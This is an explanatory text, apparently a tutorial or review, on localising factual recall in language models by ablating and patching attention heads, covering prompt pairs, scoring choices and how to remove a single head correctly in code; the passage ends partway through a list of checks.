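# Localising factual recall by ablating attention heads: answer margins on clean and corrupted prompts, and how to read their drops

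## Facts, attention heads and what ablation measures

A trained language model will usually continue the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Localising factual recall means finding out which parts of the network supply such an answer. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. In one standard method, researchers disable, or ablate, a small component called an attention head, run the model again, and measure how much the score for "Paris" has dropped relative to the score for a wrong answer. Doing this for every head gives a table of drops. The table is fairly easy to produce but harder to interpret, because a head can matter to the answer without containing any information about the Eiffel Tower.

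### From text to logits

A language model takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the older open models GPT-2 and GPT-J). For each token in the vocabulary, it computes a logit, which is a raw score for that token coming next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The odds between two tokens therefore depend only on the difference between their logits. If "Paris" had a logit of 14 and "Rome" had a logit of 11 (invented numbers), the logit difference would be 3, and "Paris" would be e³, or about 20, times as probable as "Rome", whatever the other logits were.

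Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pair the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". The first is the clean prompt, which contains the fact under study. The second is the corrupted prompt, which matches the clean one except for the key information. "Paris" is the right answer to the clean prompt, and "Rome", the right answer to the corrupted prompt, is the rival answer. The score is logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), which should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The margin is the difference between these two values, and the experiment measures how much it shrinks when each head is ablated.

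### The residual stream, heads and MLP layers

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, and much of the vocabulary for taking them apart goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Each token position starts out with a vector, the token's embedding. Every layer computes something from the vectors so far and adds its result to them. The running total at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position (the position of "in") into logits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole computation as one sum:

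final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers

A normalisation step also rescales the vector, and researchers usually treat this rescaling as a common factor on all the terms. If we do the same, the vector behind "Paris" splits exactly into contributions from named components, so it makes sense to remove one component and look at the difference.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer applies the same nonlinear transformation at every position separately, so it cannot connect "Tower" with "in". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) points out that only attention layers pass information between positions. If the model's last position holds anything specific to the Eiffel Tower, at least one attention head put it there, which is the best reason to study heads.

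Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, the usual test animal, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in total, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses it for exactly this kind of experiment. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, summing to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a value matrix, averages the results according to the weights, and multiplies the average by its own slice of the layer's output projection:

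head output at position i = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

Here x is the residual stream and A holds the attention weights. In the running example, a head at position "in" might give most of its weight to "Tower", the last token of the subject. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable parts. A determines which position the information comes from, while the product W_O·W_V determines what the head takes from there and in what form it arrives. Their description of heads as moving information is a good first picture, but W_O·W_V is a learned linear map, which can pass a vector along more or less unchanged or turn a vector for "Eiffel Tower" into one for "Paris".

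A head affects the answer along two routes. Its output goes straight into the final sum, and this contribution is its direct effect. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, compute it by multiplying the head's output with the unembedding vectors of the two competing answers and subtracting one result from the other. Every later layer also takes the head's output as part of its input, so removing the head changes what those layers compute too. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes both routes.

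### Recall from the weights and copying from the prompt

A fact in this literature has three parts: a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in) and an attribute (Paris). A model recalls the fact when it produces the attribute from a prompt that contains only the subject and the relation. If the attribute is already in the prompt, the model may copy it, which uses a different mechanism.

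Yu and colleagues set the two against each other. Their prompts state that "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland, so that the memorised answer, Warsaw, competes with the one in the text. They built 62,992 such prompts from a list of 248 capitals. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia-1.4b they found one head that pushes towards the memorised city and another that pushes towards the city in the text. Turning the memory head down raised the share of answers with the in-text city to 88% and cut the memorised ones to 4%. ("Down" here means multiplying the head's value vectors by −0.7, which reverses its output. That is a stronger intervention than removing it.)

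The difference also shows in where the last position gets its information. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens, over windows of nine layers in a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. When the window covered the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right attribute fell by up to 60%. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a similar test in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a fact stated in the prompt, "My dog's name is Pepper". Blocking attention to the stated answer removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only in the last five-layer window. Blocking attention to the subject did not reduce this benefit in any window. The two experiments use different models and scores, so their percentages aren't comparable, but the subject tokens clearly mattered in the first and the stated answer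 in the second. Researchers who use a prompt that leaks the answer will therefore be led to copying heads.

The same work warns about using head-by-head methods on newer architectures, because these methods require ordinary attention. The related model Qwen3.5-2B has blocks that fold all past tokens into a single state, so those blocks have no individual link between two tokens to cut.

### Ablation and activation patching

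Both interventions replace a component's output during a run and let the rest of the computation carry on. Barez and colleagues give one formula for the two:

effect of a component = score of the intact run − score of the run with the component's output replaced

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that should carry no relevant information, such as zeros or the component's average output over many prompts. Activation patching replaces it with the component's output from a run on another prompt. The terms overlap somewhat, and some researchers use "resample ablation" for putting a component's output from a corrupted prompt into a clean run.

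Zeroing a component and patching it test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that the activations on "The Colosseum is in" reflect several things at once: that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component removes its contribution to all of these, and the score may fall because of any of them. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language but not the landmark. Patching is therefore more precise, but it can miss components that do the same job on both prompts. For example, replacing the Colosseum activations with the Louvre ones won't reveal a component that prepares the model for a place name of some kind.

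Researchers can patch in either direction. They can run the corrupted prompt and restore one head's output to its value on the clean prompt. If "Paris" then overtakes "Rome", that head's clean output was sufficient to restore the answer. They can also run the clean prompt and replace one head's output with its value on the corrupted prompt. If "Paris" then loses its lead, the clean output was necessary to maintain the answer. Zeroing a head in a clean run also removes its clean output, so a table of ablation drops is evidence about necessity.

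Restoring and spoiling components can identify different parts of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third. If the answer needs both A and B, spoiling either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but spoiling only one has no effect because the other still works. An ablation sweep can therefore miss heads that duplicate each other's work, and a restoring sweep can miss heads that only work together.

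A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer while depending on earlier components. In another of their toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which combines the two. Restoring the neuron's output alone is enough to bring back "Prize", but the head is still needed because the neuron's clean output depends on what the head copied.

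A stricter test asks whether a set of components can produce the answer while everything outside the set stays spoiled. Sets that pass the necessity test can fail this one badly, because a computation spread over most of the network can still depend on a few heads. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports this pattern in vision-language models, though the task was naming directional relations, not factual recall. Ablating a median of 0.4% to 1.0% of the language decoder's heads, depending on the model, removed at least 90% of the effect on the logit difference. Yet getting even half of the effect from a chosen set of heads alone required leaving between 71% and 100% of all heads intact.

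### Three meanings of "this head carries the fact"

Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by two. The natural summary, that the head carries the fact, fits at least three different situations.

Ablating the head could lower the answer margin by the same two logits for any of three reasons. The head may store the fact, with its own weights turning a vector for the Eiffel Tower into a vector for Paris. It may move the fact, if earlier layers have already written something Paris-like at the position of "Tower" and the head copies it to the position of "in". Or later layers may need some output from the head that has nothing to do with Paris in particular, so the computation fails without it.

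Real heads don't always divide neatly into those that store facts and those that move information. In the account of Geva and colleagues, early MLP layers build up a rich description of the subject on its last token, information about the relation then reaches the last position, and finally attention extracts the attribute that fits. This extraction could simply be moving information. An influential claim from 2022 locates facts in mid-layer MLPs, which would leave heads mostly with transport. To check, Geva and colleagues translated the subject's vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. In the cases where an attention layer's output ranked the right attribute first, that attribute ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does much more than copy the top item. They then examined the heads' weights and found a head that maps the subject's tokens to the attribute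 in 30.2% of these cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J. This is real evidence that heads store facts, though only for a minority of cases. The check is also approximate, because it feeds the weights raw token embeddings, whereas a working head receives vectors that earlier layers have already processed.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads that illustrate the distinction. On prompts about capitals, head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10 both attend mostly to the country and pass its name to the final position. The layer-9 head's weights also partly map the country to its capital. The layer-10 head's weights have no such mapping, and the head is active even on tasks where the model takes the answer from the prompt, so it looks like a general amplifier.

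Ablating a component can stop recall by breaking a computation, without removing the stored fact. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) gives a clear example in a model with a separate memory, made up of expert modules and a router that selects among them. Zeroing either the experts or the router drove recall of single facts to near zero. The facts may well be stored in the experts, but the model can't reach them without the router, and an attention head can play the same role.

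To test whether a component carries content or later computation merely depends on its presence, Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare the effects of replacing its output with its output from another prompt and of zeroing it. The component was probably carrying content if the swap does more damage, whereas greater damage from zeroing suggests that later computation probably needed some output there, almost regardless of what it was. On factual recall in GPT-2 small, zeroing ranked the first MLP layer ninth of 24 attention and MLP layers, while their method ranked it first. Swapping that layer's output moved the answer to "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" from first place to 95th, though this is an awkward example of recall because "Yahoo" appears in the prompt. The comparison still can't distinguish storing content from moving it, because a swap disrupts both.

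Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports a claim about how that edit changes that score on the prompts tested, but does not yet identify a unique location for the behaviour. On its own, the drop supports only the "fails without it" reading. The other two readings need further evidence, for instance from the head's weights or the content of its output.

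### The procedure in outline

In a study of this kind, researchers first pick facts that the model gets right, pair each with a corrupted prompt, and choose a score. They then check that their code removes only one head at a time. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a natural way of writing the ablation that fails this check, because it acts after the output projection has mixed all the heads in the layer. Next, the researchers remove each head in turn and compute how much this reduces the margin, both in logits and as a share of the whole margin. Before interpreting the result, they compare the heads with the largest drops against matched controls, on facts that weren't used to select those heads.

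Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, followed much the same sequence in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their facts change with time, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and the paired prompt differs only in the year. They kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly. On part of the data, they selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, without using the answer's logits. On the remaining facts, they removed those heads' contributions from the subject to the last position and counted how often the right answer stopped being the top prediction. They repeated this with random heads that were in the same layers and made contributions of similar size.

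## Choosing the facts, the corrupted prompts and the score

Before removing any heads, researchers must choose which facts to test, what to change in the corrupted prompt, and how to score the answer. Each choice can change which heads rank highest.

### Facts the model gets right

Many studies take their facts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 with their work on locating and editing facts in GPT models. Each record contains a subject, a prompt template for the relation, the true answer and a false one, which can serve as the rival. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, give the example "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the true answer is "Virginia" and the false one "Milan". (The road's name gives the answer away, so this is a poor example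 of recall.)

Ablation can only disrupt recall that works, so researchers keep the facts that the model gets right. Lu and colleagues shuffled CounterFact and checked records until they had 256 usable facts for each of two models. They required both answers to be single tokens, the true answer to lead the false one by at least 1.0 logits, and noise on the subject to cut this lead by at least 0.5. They checked 390 records for Qwen3-30B and kept 65.6%, and checked 581 for Mixtral 8x7B and kept 44.1%. The two models have different sets of facts, partly because their tokenizers split words differently, which is one reason Lu and colleagues treat the results as two separate case studies.

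One model may not know all the facts that another knows, so the list of facts needs to be checked for each model. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) started with almost 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They filtered the list again for SpiritLM, which handles both text and speech, and their results cover 754 prompts.

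A right answer doesn't prove that the model recalled a fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts on which Meng and colleagues had based their conclusions about GPT-2 XL for three kinds of shortcut. The first, an answer that overlaps with the subject's name, didn't occur. They tested whether the wording alone suggested the answer by replacing the subject with a word such as "She" or "It". They tested whether a person's name suggested it by asking the model in which city or country the name was common. They flagged a prompt if the original answer was among the model's ten best guesses in either test.

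They flagged 510 prompts: 335 for the wording, 155 for the name and 20 for both. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy", which could be guessed from the name. About 190 of the unflagged prompts had subjects with fewer than 1,000 Wikipedia page views in 2019, so the model had probably not memorised them. That left about 478 prompts, or 40%, as plausible cases of exact recall. Eight prompts contained the word "not", such as "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", where the answer marked correct was "medicine".

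A flag only means that a shortcut was available, and the model may still have known the fact. But mixing the cases affects the results. Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, then repeated Geva and colleagues' experiment, which blocks attention from the last position to the subject. The block lowered the probability of the answer by 80% on exact recall and by 40% on guesses, but caused no drop on the shortcut prompts, which used invented subjects. A head that fetches information about the subject will therefore look less important if the sample contains many shortcut prompts.

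They also repeated the experiment behind the claim that mid-layer MLPs store facts. The pattern was clear only for exact recall. An even mixture of the three sets also showed it, although the other two sets didn't show it when tested alone. The results for two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

Filtering by correctness can also produce a different mix of prompts for each model. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that this happened in an earlier comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia-6.9B. The larger model can recall harder facts, so its sample probably had a higher proportion of prompts that required recall than GPT-2's did.

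Requiring a minimum margin removes some of the bad prompts. If a prompt about an athlete ends in "professionally plays the sport of ice", the next word will be "hockey" whoever the athlete is, so changing the subject hardly moves the logit difference and the margin is close to zero. In Saynova and colleagues' data, adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer for 22 of the 1,209 prompts, 18 of which they had flagged for their wording. Prompts about people also need the name test, because a prompt the model can answer by guessing from a name will easily meet the minimum margin. If we replace Giuseppe Angeli with someone who has a Japanese name, the answer changes from Italy to Japan and the margin is large, even if neither person appeared in the model's training data.

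### Answers of more than one token

The logit difference is simplest to use when each answer is a single token. That token has to match the text that would follow the prompt, including any leading space. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is in" is " Paris", which is a different token from "Paris" without the space.

Some tokenizers split more of the answers into several tokens. Saynova and colleagues encountered this with Llama 2, where the next token after "Nikephoros III Botaneiates passed away in" is "Constantin", the beginning of "Constantinople". Researchers can drop such facts, but this biases the sample towards short and common names. They can instead score only the first token, but this fails if the two answers start with the same token. "South Korea" and "South Africa" may well share the first token "South", and then the logit difference is zero whether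 or not the model can recall the fact.

The remaining option is to score the whole answer, as Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, do with Qwen2.5 models. They add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

They then subtract the total for the wrong answer from the total for the right one. For single-token answers, this equals the logit difference. Churina and colleagues used the first-token logit difference for their layer-by-layer analysis and reported that the two scores agreed on the few multi-token answers they had.

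The summed score has its own bias. It favours shorter answers, because each extra token adds another negative number. This matters most when deciding whether the model knows the fact. It matters less for an ablation drop, because researchers score the same two answers before and after removing the head, so much of the bias cancels. Researchers also need to check at which positions they remove the head. Churina and colleagues zero it only at the last position of the prompt, which directly affects the first answer token. The model predicts later answer tokens from later positions, where the head is still active.

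### What a pair can reveal

A pair reveals only components that respond to the difference between its two prompts, so it helps to vary more than the landmark. The Colosseum prompts of Heimersheim and Nanda yield one pair that varies the subject and one that varies the relation:

| What varies | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Right answer and rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The Colosseum is in the city of | The Louvre is in the city of | Rome, Paris |
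| Relation | The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Rome, Italy |

The subject pair should reveal a head that fetches information about the landmark, but not one that reads "city of" and raises all city names equally. The relation pair should reveal the "city of" head and miss one that delivers everything about the Colosseum, including both "Rome" and "Italy". The model needs both heads to answer the question, so a study that uses only subject pairs will miss the "city of" head.

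Small changes in which token to corrupt can matter just as much. Zhang and Nanda show this on a task where GPT-2 small reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three late heads that copy the name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of these heads with every combination of corruption method and score. When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, they found all three with five of the six combinations. They recommend trying several choices of token where the prompt allows it.

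### Token swaps and Gaussian noise

There are two common ways to corrupt the subject. A token swap replaces it with a similar subject, such as the Louvre for the Colosseum. Gaussian noise leaves the words in place and adds random numbers to their embeddings, usually with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Noise is more convenient because a swap needs a second subject with a different answer and, ideally, the same number of tokens.

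Equal length matters because patching copies an output from one position to the same position in another prompt. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) drops every pair whose prompts differ in length. A study that only sets heads to zero could use prompts of different lengths, but it would need matching lengths to insert outputs from the corrupted prompt.

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 comparison is still the main reason to prefer swaps. Their dataset, PairedFacts, contains 145 pairs of prompts drawn from Meng and colleagues' set. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt served once as the clean one. The main text reports 49.0% as GPT-2 XL's accuracy on PairedFacts, but the appendix describes the same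 figure as the average probability of the correct token, which seems more likely. The average logit difference was 6.85.

They ran the corrupted prompt and restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak hardly stood out under swaps. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swaps.

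Restoring layers in groups also contributed to the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers, they saw at most a weak peak in the middle of the network with either method. Restoring several layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects.

The experiments show that the choice of corruption can change a localisation result a good deal, in a direction that is hard to predict. Noise did not always give the sharper concentration. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper concentration, by up to four times, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

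Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off distribution, meaning that its layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Their evidence comes from the task with John and Mary. On clean prompts, the three name-copying heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads behaved normally and attended to the other name. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. So noise removed the information about which name was correct, but it also disrupted the heads that would have used it.

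The damage was also harder to repair under noise. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of an earlier group of heads that control where the name-copying heads attend. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the logit difference returned to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise. One early head that normally helps with the task appeared to hurt it under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusions. The evidence comes from a task in which the model copies a name from the prompt, but the worry also applies to factual recall, because noise on the subject's embeddings reaches the early heads directly there too.

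The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the noise is even slightly weaker than usual, the model can sometimes still recover the correct answer.

Lu and colleagues, Modica and colleagues, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still use noise to study newer models. The diffusion paper reports much the same pattern in all four of its models as Meng and colleagues did, with an early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token and a late site, mostly attention, at the answer position. Because it uses the same corruption as the 2022 work, this result doesn't show whether the early peak would still appear if the subject were swapped instead of noised. The amount of noise meant by "three standard deviations" can also differ between studies. The diffusion paper measures the spread of the subject tokens' embeddings, whereas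 Lu and colleagues use the whole embedding matrix.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) also use noise, on an 8-billion-parameter model whose output switches from English to French when triggered by a hidden Latin phrase. Citing Zhang and Nanda, they note that noise can also be too strong, which may disrupt the model's capabilities. For factual recall, the comparison of peak heights under noise and swaps still comes from GPT-2 models.

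Swaps are the better default for an ablation study. If a fact has no suitable partner, noise is an alternative, preferably averaged over several random draws. Kulumba and colleagues used five draws per prompt, and Lu and colleagues used one.

### Logit difference, log-probability, probability and accuracy

Researchers can score the answer by its logit difference, its log-probability, its probability, or simply by whether it is the model's top prediction. To see how much this matters, take an invented head that adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" and leaves every other logit alone. Removing it has the following effect on three prompts that differ in how likely "Paris" is to begin with:

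| Probability of "Paris" with the head | Without the head | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 points | 0.01 | 2 |
| 76% | 30% | 46 points | 0.93 | 2 |
| 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.3 points | 1.99 | 2 |

The head does exactly the same thing each time, and only the logit difference reflects this. Probability makes the head look about fifty times as important on the second prompt as on the first. Log-probability works well when the answer is unlikely but hardly changes when the answer is already very likely. Accuracy would probably change only on the second prompt, and only if some other token had a probability above 30% after the removal.

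Heimersheim and Nanda's main argument for the logit difference is that components add their outputs to the residual stream. A head can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not a fixed number of percentage points to the answer's probability, because the change in probability also depends on what all the other components have contributed.

The logit difference is also continuous, so it captures partial effects, and it doesn't change when a component raises both answers' logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda still suggest computing several scores, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run. When the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

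Accuracy is the riskiest score for a sweep over single heads. Many components usually contribute to an answer, but accuracy attributes the whole effect to whichever one pushes the answer over the threshold. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports accuracies of 0.0% on one task and 99.5% on another. Accuracy can't fall below 0.0%, and at 99.5% it can stay the same even when an ablation lowers the log-probability of the answer.

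Lu and colleagues found an effect that accuracy would have missed. Their models replace each ordinary MLP layer with a set of smaller modules called experts. Restoring one expert in Qwen3 raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average and made the true answer more probable in 67.2% of the 128 test cases, but it didn't make the true answer the top prediction in any of them.

The choice of score can change which subject tokens show the larger effect. In the PairedFacts experiment, Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens. With token swaps, the ratio was 4.33 when scored by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under logit difference. The evidence that recall happens specifically at the last subject token therefore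 looks much stronger when measured by probability.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the task with John and Mary. Restoring a harmful head in a corrupted run should lower the probability of "Mary", but after a swap this was already only 0.03 on average, so it had little room to fall. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant lowering the probability by about 0.027. One of the two lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and neither harmful head was detected. The logit difference, which has no lower limit, still detected both.

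In an ablation study, the same problem occurs when probabilities are close to 100%. Removing a harmful head from a clean run should make "Paris" more likely, but if "Paris" already has a probability of 99%, it can gain at most one percentage point. Filtering for facts that the model knows well makes this worse, because it selects the prompts where the probability has the least room to rise.

Newer work mostly uses logit differences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, rejects probability differences because they gave a noisy signal when the right token was already unlikely. But Modica and colleagues still score only the probability of the right answer. Without a rival answer to compare it with, they can't control for components that raise both.

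### When general damage looks like an effect

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can increase either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. In a corrupted run, the model strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model makes its predictions more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit most. The logit difference then rises as though the patch had restored some knowledge of the fact.

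General damage to the model can look like the loss of a specific fact, even when a study measures both prompts. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, for a margin of 6. If removing a head did so much harm that the model gave every token the same logit, both differences and the margin would fall to 0. Removing the only head that carried the locations of the two landmarks would produce the same result.

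Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the two answers separately as well as at their difference. If "Paris" becomes less likely on the clean prompt while other cities hold steady or take its place, the effect is at least specific to the answer. If unrelated words gain probability on both prompts, the removal has probably done general damage. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, so it helps to subtract the average logit before comparing individual logits.

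Lu and colleagues measured the change in each answer's logit separately. Their expert added 0.463 to the logit difference, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the true answer and 0.069 from a lower one for the false answer. When they inserted the expert's contribution from a different fact, the logit difference fell by 0.032, so the increase depended on using the right fact and was not merely a generic effect.

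### The rival answer

The rival determines what counts as knowing the answer. Take three invented heads. One raises the logits of all city names by 2, the next does this only for French cities, and the last only for "Paris". Removing each of them lowers the logit difference by the following amounts, depending on the rival:

| Head raises | Rival "the" | Rival "Rome" | Rival "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
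| All cities | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| French cities | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only "Paris" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With "the" as the rival, the study finds every head that helps the model produce a city. With "Rome", it finds the heads that carry some information about where the Eiffel Tower is, even if only the country. With "Lyon", it finds only the heads that distinguish Paris from other French cities. None of these rivals is the correct choice in general. Knowing that the tower is in France is part of knowing where it is, so using "Lyon" leaves some real knowledge out of the measurement.

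CounterFact's built-in rivals vary in how close they are to the right answer. A model can rank "Virginia" above "Milan" using only the cue that a state route is probably in America. Churina and colleagues chose closer rivals, such as "Marseille" against "Paris" for the capital of France. Lu and colleagues list their use of a single rival per fact as a limitation. Averaging over several wrong answers can avoid this. Kulumba and colleagues similarly compare the average logit of a set of French words with that of a set of English words.

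In a token swap, the rival is the right answer to the corrupted prompt, so one head can contribute to the margin twice. A head that looks up the locations of landmarks may add 2 to "Paris" on the clean prompt and 2 to "Rome" on the corrupted one. Removing it lowers the clean logit difference by 2 and raises the corrupted one by 2, so the margin shrinks by 4. A subject scrambled by noise has no right answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take the rival from the matching swap. The noisy prompt doesn't particularly favour "Rome", so the same head may contribute only on the clean prompt, and a drop of 4 logits under a swap could correspond to a drop of 2 under noise.

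## Removing exactly one attention head

Transformer code usually joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix, without computing each head's contribution to the residual stream separately. To remove one head, researchers have to change its output before this multiplication.

### Where the heads mix

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a vector of 64 numbers at every token position, which is the weighted average of its value vectors. Call these vectors z₁ to z₁₂. The layer then does three things:

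1. It places the 12 vectors end to end, giving a vector z of 768 numbers.
2. It multiplies z by the output projection W_O, a matrix of 768 by 768.
3. It adds the result to the residual stream at the same position.

If we write vectors as rows, as GPT-2's code does, the first 64 rows of W_O multiply only z₁, the next 64 multiply only z₂, and so on. We can therefore cut W_O into 12 blocks of rows, one per head:

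layer output = z·W_O = z₁·W_O¹ + z₂·W_O² + … + z₁₂·W_O¹²

Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the concatenated head outputs by W_O gives the same result as summing a separate term for each head, and that programmers often prefer the single large multiplication because it is more efficient. Removing head 1 means deleting the term z₁·W_O¹ from the sum. Setting z₁ to zero before the multiplication does this and leaves the other 11 terms unchanged.

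The layer's output also has 768 numbers, so it is tempting to treat the first 64 as head 1's share. But every output number, or channel, is a sum over all the heads:

output channel c = Σₕ zₕ · (column c of W_Oʰ)

Zeroing the first 64 output channels removes part of every head's contribution and keeps whatever head 1 added to the other 704 channels.

A toy layer with two heads that each output one number shows the difference between removing a head and zeroing an output channel. Let z = (3, 1), and let W_O have the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). Head 1 contributes 3·(1, 1) = (3, 3) and head 2 contributes 1·(2, −1) = (2, −1), so the layer's output is (5, 2). Removing head 1 leaves (2, −1). Zeroing the first output channel leaves (0, 2), where the 2 is the sum of 3 from head 1 and −1 from head 2.

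Now suppose that the logit difference is simply the first channel minus the second:

| Edit | Layer output | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) | 3 | |
| Remove head 1 | (2, −1) | 3 | 0 |
| Zero the first output channel | (0, 2) | −2 | 5 |
| Remove head 2 | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Zero the second output channel | (5, 0) | 5 | −2 |

Head 2 supplies the whole logit difference, but the wrong edit credits it to head 1 and makes head 2 look harmful. The results can be just as wrong in real models. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports almost no correlation between the two methods' results in GPT-2 small, and no overlap between their top five heads. The faulty version came from existing code, so people do make this mistake in practice.

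GPT-2's code raises no error, because the projection's input and output have the same length. In other models, the lengths can differ. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), a study of how models retrieve items from a compressed record of the prompt, uses the Qwen3-0.6B architecture. Its 16 heads of width 128 give the projection 2,048 inputs, but the residual stream is only 1,024 wide, so the projection has 1,024 outputs. Code that zeroes the output in steps of 128 runs out of channels after eight heads. Slicing past the end of a vector raises no error in Python, so the other eight heads would all show a drop of exactly zero.

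Even a correctly placed edit can remove only half a head at a time here. This happens if the code calculates a head's width by dividing the width of the residual stream by the number of heads, which gives 64. The safe method is to divide the length of the projection's input by the number of heads.

### The hook and three checks

Researchers usually make the edit with a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. An ordinary forward hook receives that part's output. A pre-hook receives its input and can change it first. Removing a head takes a pre-hook on the output projection, which is called `c_proj` in GPT-2's code and `o_proj` in Llama's. In pseudocode, counting heads and positions from zero:

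```
def remove_head(attention, head, positions, replacement = 0):
    proj  = attention.output_projection
    width = proj.input_length // attention.number_of_query_heads
    start = head * width

    def before_projection(z):        # z[prompt, position, channel]
        z = copy(z)
        z[:, positions, start : start + width] = replacement
        return z

    return proj.add_pre_hook(before_projection)
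```

A change in the logits doesn't prove that the hook is right, since the wrong hook changes them too. Three checks are more informative:

1. Record the projection's input with and without the hook. Only the chosen head's slice should differ, and only at the chosen positions.
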